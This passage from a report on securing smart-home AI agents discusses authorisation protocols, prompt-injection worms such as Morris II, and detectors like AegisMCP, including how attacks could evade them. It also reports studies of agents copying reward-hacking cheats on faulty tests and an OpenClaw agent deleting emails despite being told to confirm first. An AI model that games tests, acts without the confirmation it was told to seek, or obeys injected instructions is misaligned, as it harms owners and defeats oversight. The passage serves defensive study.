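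A broker can use topic permissions to limit which programs read from or publish to each topic. These permissions could let the vacuum maker's agent publish the vacuum's status but not a command to the lock. DJI's servers lacked a similar check in the Romo breach.

All three remedies are well established in other systems, but Zhan and colleagues did not test them and found none in the open-source agent software they used. The remedies should also make the coordinating agent less likely to refuse its operator, because ordinary software could discard forged messages before the model read them. A second way to reach the operator is still useful if a key stops working.

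### What MCP and Agent2Agent check

MCP now has fairly strict rules for access tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, requires an agent to request a token for a particular server. That server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. A vacuum maker's server therefore could not use the assistant's token on the hub's server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision also reinforces a rule that the credentials identifying the agent's software stay tied to the service that issued them.

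These rules leave gaps in a home because authorisation is optional in MCP, and they are not meant for a server that runs as a local program and exchanges text directly with the agent. Such a server takes its credentials from the computer it runs on. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute, warns that people often leave credentials unprotected in settings files and logs.

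An agent's permissions can also grow as it works. If a token's scope is too narrow for a task, then under MCP the agent's software is supposed to request a new token that covers both the missing permission and the earlier ones. An owner who approves several such requests may end up giving the agent much more access than any one task needs.

MCP's defaults affect a lot of software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

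Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for requests from one agent to another. An early version required the receiving agent's server to authenticate every request, but left others to supply the credentials. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes what has changed since then. AGNTCY offers its own identity service for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out what A2A lacks, but the paper supports its main points with the text of the A2A specification.

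Version 1.0, released in March 2026, requires a permission check on every operation. An agent can publish a signed description of itself so that others can confirm which internet domain it came from. It can also pause a task to ask for authorisation, and the request can pass back through a chain of agents until it reaches a person.

A2A does not define what the person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The product's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to A2A has to define these. If someone approves one visit from a technician, the vacuum maker's agent should not be able to use that approval to open the door again the following week.

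A2A also has no standard field for the action an agent is requesting. The receiving agent infers it from free text, so a simple filter cannot look for "unlock" in a fixed place. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the action. The declaration could only narrow the sender's permissions, and the receiving agent would still check the action it was about to take.

### Passing on part of a permission

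An agent that needs help with a task should pass on only the permissions the helper needs. Many agents instead log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that a service can tell which of them made a request.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed arrangement with three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third, signed by the user, states what the agent may do for that user. This delegation token refers to the other two and should include an expiry time or a way to cancel it. The paper recommends limits on specific resources, because ordinary software can enforce them even when someone has tricked the model.

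The household could narrow a permission at each step:

1. The owner allows the assistant to start the vacuum and read its floor plan until midnight.
2. The assistant allows the vacuum maker's agent to start the vacuum once between 10 and 11 am and to read the floor plan during that hour.
3. The vacuum maker's agent allows a mapping service to read the floor plan for five minutes.

Each permission must fit within the one before it. The mapping service cannot start the vacuum, and no agent or service in the chain can unlock the door, because the owner's original permission did not include the lock. Software on the vacuum or the hub has to check the whole chain, since a hijacked agent could claim more permission than it received.

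This kind of narrowing is not yet a standard part of A2A. AGNTCY can already enforce rules about which tools an agent may use, but permissions that belong to one task and narrow at every step are still on its list of future work. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and help narrow those permissions. The IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, also has a July working draft on agent authentication and authorisation.

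Payment systems tie approval more closely to a particular action. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed authorisation refers to the contents of one transaction. It also cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a check to ensure each authorisation works only once. A similar approval for a door could name the lock and the time, and expire after one use.

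NIST's own project is at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for views on standards for agents in February 2026 in a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still listed it as "Soliciting Comments" in mid-November. (The page uses SI, for "Super Intelligence", in place of AI.)

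Homes are not the project's main focus. In its blog post, NIST calls consumer agents the harder case, because a company may not be able to tell an agent from its owner when both use the same login. Work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity is still at an early stage.

### When a hijacked agent signs the message

A signature shows which key signed a message, but not why the agent sent it. If a stranger's email tricks the owner's phone agent into asking the assistant to open the door, the agent's software signs the request as usual. The assistant receives a valid message with a new message number and a permitted topic.

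In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed how planted text could travel this way with an email worm called Morris II. Their emails contained instructions that made an AI mail assistant reveal personal data and copy the same instructions into its outgoing messages. Another assistant that read one of those messages could then do the same. The researchers ran the worm in a test email system with models that are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current products.

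Checking the sender would not stop such a worm, because each email comes from the real account of someone the recipient may know. Whether the worm spreads depends on how many other assistants each infected assistant emails and how often those assistants obey. If each one emailed 50 others and 2.3 per cent obeyed, the lowest hijack rate in Gray Swan's tests, it would infect an average of 1.15 more, just enough for the outbreak to grow. The worm could not spread from the restricted mail session described earlier, because the assistant cannot send email in that session.

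The phone agent's software could show where a request began by adding a label, such as "this session has read outside mail", to the signed message. The home assistant's software would then ask the owner before unlocking the door. The phone agent's model must not write or remove the label, because the email may have altered its behavior. DualView, described earlier, also tracks untrusted text when one agent passes it to another.

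The label can be trusted only if the software around the model has not been compromised. An intruder who controls the whole phone can attach a false label and sign it. The home assistant should also limit what the phone agent may request, and approval for the door should come from a device the intruder does not control.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

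When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in that experiment saw whatever their teammates happened to submit. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, which gives stronger evidence that seeing one causes cheating. With one accepted cheat instead of none, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from 44 to 96 per cent, gpt-4.1's from 9 to 86 and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17 to 58.

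The instructions also affected how often agents cheated. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Among agents with an empty file who were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the file that was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 agents out of 80 cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the check had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated in that case.

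Unlike some models, Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow its teammates, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so this result does not show that one company's agents are always safer.

All the tasks involved programming, so the 94 per cent figure is not an estimate for homes, but similar conditions could arise there. If a vacuum's agent gets credit for a clean kitchen whenever the motor has run for 30 minutes, it might run the vacuum in one corner for that long, and other agents could read about this success in a shared log. A sensible precaution would be to remove rejected shortcuts from what agents read but keep them in the owner's log.

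Switching to a new agent may also help. When the same conversation continued, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole house

A group of agents can cause harm even if each one does its job correctly. In the example household, one agent might turn the boiler off to save gas while another opens a window for fresh air. If neither is responsible for preventing frozen pipes, each may leave the problem to the other.

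In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in software projects. They asked one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program could not both catch nearly every case and meet its cost target.

Programs built by teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by one agent. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was only three points for the same model. How an agent behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

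Agents in teams tested the complete sepsis program less often, found harm less often and were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on that task, but less on the news task. Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part of it.

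The study used only Claude models and no household tasks. Someone probably also needs to be responsible for the whole result in a home, but an agent with authority over every device would be a valuable target for an attacker. A household can have one agent look for conflicts and still rely on a fixed minimum temperature to keep the pipes from freezing.

### One agent per person or one for the household

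People who live together may each have their own agent but share a thermostat, a calendar and a shopping account. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with separate agents for each user. In the test closest to home life, groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food, reserved restaurants or booked trips. One person in the group made a particular request, and some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

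A single agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents that could message each other. The separate agents usually sent the information, and it reached the inbox of the agent placing the order in 94 to 99 per cent of completed team runs. But that agent often had not read it in time, and the message was in the text available to the model in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs.

In reruns of failed cases, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 73.1 per cent when software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5 per cent without the block. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference.

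Agents can perform worse when they message each other directly. In a simulated clinic where agents shared patient notes and a calendar, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them. Two assistants controlling a thermostat might likewise do better with a shared schedule than by negotiating. Requiring an agent to read every message before it acts could also expose it to planted text from another person's hijacked agent.

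These tests measured coordination, not resistance to attack. A shared agent that coordinates well may also connect more of the household's accounts. Suppose a second person with their own mailbox moves into the example household and all the original permissions remain. The table shows how many other components a malicious email to the first person could then reach.

| Arrangement | Within reach |
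|---|---:|
| One shared agent that reads both mailboxes | 8 of 10 |
| Two agents that cannot message each other | 7 of 11 |
| Two agents that obey each other's messages | 9 of 11 |

The email can affect the front door in all three cases, because every agent can command the hub. Separate agents protect the second person's mailbox only if neither agent can steer the other. A shared agent that controls the heating and lights but has no access to anyone's mail would keep much of the benefit of coordination without linking the two mailboxes.

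## How can a household notice a bad action, stop it and recover?

A malicious email can still lead to a command to open the front door, however the example household divides its agents. Narrow permissions would block that command, but an owner may have allowed the assistant to open the door for deliveries or set the permissions wrongly. A person or another program then has to notice the bad action, stop the agent and undo the damage.

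### What a household can watch

| Record | Where to keep it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The software between the agent and its tools | An unlock command at 3 a.m. | Commands that take another route, such as a phone app |
| Device states | The hub | A door left unlocked while everyone is out | Why the state changed |
| Network traffic | The router | An agent's computer contacting an unfamiliar company | The content of encrypted commands, and radio commands to a lock |

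The agent should not keep the only copy of its own log, because an attacker who steers it could make it delete entries. Zhan and colleagues later added a record-keeping agent to their home testbed that issues no commands and holds no device credentials. It saves task assignments, device changes and recoveries, with the sender and time, in an archive that keeps every earlier version. Because it works from copies of the agents' messages, it would miss a forged command sent straight to another agent's inbox, but the hub's log would still show that the device had changed.

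### Looking for suspicious sequences of tool calls

Each step of an attack can look harmless. An agent may have good reasons to read a settings file, summarise it, write a log entry and contact a website, but together these steps can amount to theft. Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *AegisMCP*, built a detector that looks for such sequences on home hardware:

1. A program between the agent and its MCP servers records each tool call and each newly installed server. A network monitor records where outgoing traffic goes and how much there is. Neither stores the content.
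2. Every ten seconds, the detector turns these events into a graph that links agents, tools, devices and internet addresses.
3. It scores new links by how unusual they are, how long the chain of calls is, whether the agent has just installed a server and whether the destination is new.
4. It adds up the weighted scores and raises an alert if the total passes a threshold.

The test home had 19 emulated devices and one real camera with a siren. A small computer with a low-power Intel processor ran both the home and the detector. The researchers generated one to two days of household activity, in which about 10 per cent of the sessions were attacks.

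With the threshold set to allow false alarms on at most 2 per cent of normal sessions, AegisMCP caught 55.7 per cent of the attack sessions. A detector that used only network traffic caught 12.7 per cent, and one that followed the order of tool calls caught 22.8 per cent. Watching the agent's tools works better than watching the router alone, but AegisMCP still missed more than four in ten attack sessions.

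Even that figure may overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers labelled most sessions with simple rules, such as a new server followed by a call to one of its tools, and the detector scores some of the same patterns. The attacks behind the figure stole data or installed a malicious server. The researchers also staged a night-time unlocking and a silenced alarm, but they give no separate detection rate for them.

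The paper's reported alert time of less than a second covers only computing. The detector first waits for its ten-second window to close, then two more seconds for late events. A command issued at a random moment would wait about seven seconds on average, and a lock would have opened long before then.

AegisMCP cannot see commands that bypass MCP, and an attacker could try to evade it by spreading the steps over several sessions. An intruder who controlled the computer it runs on could switch it off. AegisMCP would probably also miss the false train time described earlier, because the assistant would make exactly the calls the owner requested.

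### Can a language model recognise an abnormal home?

Another approach is to show a model the state of the home and ask whether anything is wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,400 samples, half of them normal. Some were snapshots of 62 devices, with faults such as a heater and an air conditioner running together. Others were sequences of up to 4,732 events, with faults such as a tap left running for hours. The researchers combined recordings from real homes with routines written by GPT-5, then edited normal samples to create the faults.

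On snapshots, GPT-5 found 68.9 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 5.5 per cent of the normal samples. Gemini 3 Pro found 85.2 per cent of the faults but raised false alarms on 29.7 per cent of normal samples.

Sequences were much harder for the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, at 67.6 per cent. F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of alerts that were correct, and a program that flagged every sequence would have scored 66.7 per cent. The models were also poor at identifying the cause. The overlap between the devices they picked and the devices at fault averaged 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

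The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. Until someone tests the newer ones, an assistant's report that the house looks normal is weak evidence.

### How many false alarms that means in a week

Weekly false alarms equal normal actions a day times seven times the false-alarm rate. The table assumes 40 actions a day and one check per action.

| Detector and task | Bad cases caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms a week |
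|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AegisMCP, tool calls | 55.7% | 2% | 6 |
| GPT-5, snapshots | 68.9% | 5.5% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, snapshots | 85.2% | 29.7% | 83 |
| GPT-5, sequences | 48.8% | 22.2% | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequences | 91.0% | 78.2% | 219 |

The detectors were tested on different tasks, so the table is a guide to how much nuisance each might cause, not a ranking. *AegisMCP* also reports 0.072 false alarms an hour in its simulated home, or about 12 a week.

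Attacks are rare, so nearly all of AegisMCP's six alarms a week would be false. If the household suffered one attack a year, AegisMCP would raise about 290 false alarms in that time and have a 56 per cent chance of catching the attack. Roughly one alarm in 500 would be real, and the owner would probably have stopped reading them by the time it came.

Even a highly accurate detector can raise frequent false alarms. *Aegis* (2019), an unrelated detector for SmartThings homes, learned how devices normally respond to people's activities and was more than 95 per cent accurate. In a home with 280 normal actions a week, an error rate of 5 per cent on those actions would produce 14 false alarms a week.

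Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) presents a network monitor that adds up the evidence from successive odd events before it reports a device. That suits a TV box that attacks other devices for days, but a single harmful action, such as opening a door, may be over before the monitor has enough evidence to report it.

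A few fixed rules are likely to work better for the most dangerous actions than a detector that has to learn what is normal. The hub could sound an alarm if the door unlocks while no resident is home, if the indoor temperature falls below 8°C, or if someone adds a new administrator. Because these events are rare, the alarm would seldom sound.

### Half a second to stop a lock

Zhan and colleagues conclude that an automatic monitor could intervene before a door lock finishes moving. Their light commands took 117 milliseconds, which they compare with about 500 for a lock and one to two seconds for a motorised valve. Their testbed contained no lock, so the 500 milliseconds is an assumption.

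On those figures, a monitor that read the confirmed record would have about 380 milliseconds left. A command to reverse the lock would have to go through the same broker and hub, which took about 93 milliseconds to deliver a command to a light. If the lock command took as long, the monitor would have nearly 300 milliseconds to decide, which is plenty for a simple rule but too short for a person to read an alert. Some locks may also not act on a second command until the bolt has stopped.

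It is safer to check the command before the hub sends it, because the check can then finish before the motor starts. This is the only option for some electronic switches, which the researchers say operate in less than five milliseconds.

### When the monitor loses sight of the agent

An agent that runs on a phone can lose its connection. When Zhan and colleagues switched off their phone's Wi-Fi, its agent took 35.7 seconds to come back online over a backup USB cable, and almost all of that time was spent restoring the network. In a separate test, reconnecting to the message broker alone took 9.3 milliseconds, so faster messaging software would not have helped.

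While the agent's connection switched from Wi-Fi to a USB cable, the agent could not receive an order to stop or report what it had just done. An attacker who can disrupt the Wi-Fi could send a command just before doing so, which would delay the command's appearance in the agent's log. A phone would normally switch to mobile data instead of a USB cable, and the researchers expect that switch to be faster.

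One suggestion is to postpone dangerous actions while the network is unstable. The hub could enforce this by refusing to unlock the door whenever it cannot reach the program that checks and records commands. The hub should also keep its own log, which would show the last command even if the phone never reconnected.

Monitoring tool calls or device states would also have missed the testbed's silent switch to a cloud model, which only network monitoring revealed. A router could alert the owner whenever the agent's computer looks up an address not on an approved list. The researchers also propose blocking the cloud fallback for sensitive data, or having the software log each use of it.

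### A stop button that does not go through the agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, found an OpenClaw agent deleting emails even though Yue had told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post afterwards (reproduced in Willison, 2026). OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only after Yue ran to the computer and shut down every process on it.

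The orders to stop went to the agent as more text for the model to interpret. A reliable stop button has to work on something the model doesn't control, such as the program that adds the access token to each command. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Home Assistant test setup in which the user can instantly grant or revoke the agent's access, and the agent can use only tools that the researchers wrote by hand.

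In the example household, one button should cut the assistant off from the hub, the mail account and the shopping account. If it cut only the link to the hub, the assistant could still spend money and delete mail. The hub should stay on, because the household's phones and wall switches may depend on it.

### What each device should do when the agent is cut off

Switching everything off would be a dangerous response, because devices differ in which state is safe.

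| Device | What it should do without the agent | What people must still be able to use |
|---|---|---|
| Door lock | Leave the bolt where it is and alert the household if the door is unlocked | A handle inside, and a key or keypad outside |
| Boiler | Follow its own thermostat, within a fixed minimum and maximum | The buttons on the thermostat |
| Smoke alarm | Keep detecting smoke and sounding the alarm | The test and silence buttons |
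| Oven | Turn off | The knobs |
| Camera | Keep recording, but stop sending video to the agent | A lens cover or the plug |
| Robot vacuum | Stop | The power button |

If a lock loses contact, leaving the bolt where it is avoids two problems. A lock that opened automatically would help a burglar who could jam the Wi-Fi, and one that locked automatically might shut a child out in the cold. The inside handle has to work in every case so that people can escape a fire.

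Turning a boiler off in freezing weather is unsafe, and running it continuously is no safer. The temperature limits should be stored in the thermostat or the boiler, because an automation on the hub stops running if someone unplugs the hub in a panic. A smoke alarm should never depend on the agent. The agent can pass on a warning to someone's phone, but it should have no command that silences the alarm.

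The household can test these arrangements before an attack by disconnecting the assistant for an evening and checking, for example, that someone can still turn up the heating.

### The order of recovery

1. Disconnect the agent from the hub and from every account, so that it can do no further harm. Copy the logs before a later step erases them.
2. Revoke its access tokens, because a copied token still works while the agent is off.
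3. Remove the planted email or invitation and anything it left behind, including entries in the agent's memory, automations, mail-forwarding rules and new door PINs. An automation that unlocks the door at 3 a.m. needs no agent to run it.
4. Take any device that may contain malware off the internet, then reset and update it.
5. Change the passwords, using a clean device, before reconnecting anything.
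6. Restore the agent's access in stages, starting with lights and heating and leaving the lock and payments until last. If the trouble returns, the most recent stage is the first place to look.

Cleaning an infected device offline, then changing its password before reconnecting it, protects against both password theft and reinfection. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) examines QSnatch, malware that infects QNAP network storage devices. QSnatch survives a restart, blocks updates and displays a fake login page that records passwords, so an owner who changes the password before removing the malware could give the new one to the attacker. A device cleaned of Mirai can be infected again within minutes if it goes back online with its old password.

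The owner may have to download an update manually, because QSnatch changes the address from which the device gets its updates. QNAP's instructions listed 84 actions, which the internet provider in the study condensed into nine steps. About 30 per cent of the customers with infected devices still had QSnatch after 180 days. On average, QSnatch infections lasted about three times as long as Windows malware infections and five times as long as Mirai infections.

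Recovery takes fewer steps if the agent misbehaved without an attacker. The owner needs to disconnect it, restore what it deleted or changed, and narrow its permissions before using it again. Changing passwords would not help in this case, but the two cases can look alike at first, so it is sensible to keep the tokens revoked until the owner can tell from the logs what happened.

### What gets owners to act

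Warnings alone have a poor record. The internet provider that worked with Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to one of three groups, one of which was quarantined. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, including banks and webmail, and saw a page explaining how to clean their devices. They could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form.

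| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Email made no measurable difference, but quarantine did, probably because it is hard to ignore a connection that has stopped working. Many devices in the group that received no notice probably lost their infection because someone switched them off. Rewriting the quarantine page in plainer language had no clear effect.

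*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later trial of what customers did after a notice. The researchers assigned 177 customers to the same three kinds of group and surveyed 95 of them. The notice listed five steps: find the smart devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password. Of the customers who received it, 92 per cent said they had taken at least one step, but only 24 per cent had taken all five. Taking all five raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32 per cent.

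People who seek help do not always fix the problem either. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Japanese website that checked 114,747 users' home connections and found malware on 171. Only 67 of those users came back for another check, and 59 of them had improved. The paper gives this as a success rate of 88 per cent, but those 59 users are 35 per cent of everyone who had malware. Some of the others may have fixed the problem without returning. Among surveyed users who had taken no action, 30 per cent did not know how.

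An internet provider would have trouble spotting a hijacked assistant, so the company that runs the assistant is better placed to act. It could suspend door commands and payments until the owner has reviewed the log, while leaving the lights and music working. Like quarantine, this would get the owner's attention. But even a partial suspension would be intolerable if false alarms caused six a week, so only the clearest signs of trouble should trigger it.

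### When the administrator is the danger

All this assumes that whoever runs the system wants to protect everyone in the home. An abusive partner who holds the administrator account can watch the cameras, read the logs, change the locks' PINs and turn down the heating, all with valid commands. A detector that learns from the home's usual activity would treat this behaviour as normal too.

The usual recovery steps can then make matters worse. The abuser receives the alerts, can see that someone has revoked a token, and can restore it within minutes. The abuser may also react violently to losing control. Someone in this position may be safer if they first get advice from a domestic abuse service, using a phone or computer the abuser cannot monitor, and save evidence before resetting anything.

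Manufacturers could reduce the administrator's power without handing it to someone else. Any adult in the home should be able to see who has access, disconnect the agent, and remove their own phone, voice profile and accounts without the administrator's approval. Letting any adult disconnect the agent is fairly safe as long as keys, switches and thermostats still work by hand.

Sharing the power to remove other people is riskier, because an abuser could use it to lock a partner out. Software cannot reliably tell which of two residents is the victim. A former partner who keeps the administrator account can still open the door after moving out, and changing the Wi-Fi password will not stop commands that arrive through the maker's servers. The company's support staff may help after a separation, for example by checking who now lives at the address, but they need a procedure that does not simply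 trust whoever set up the account.
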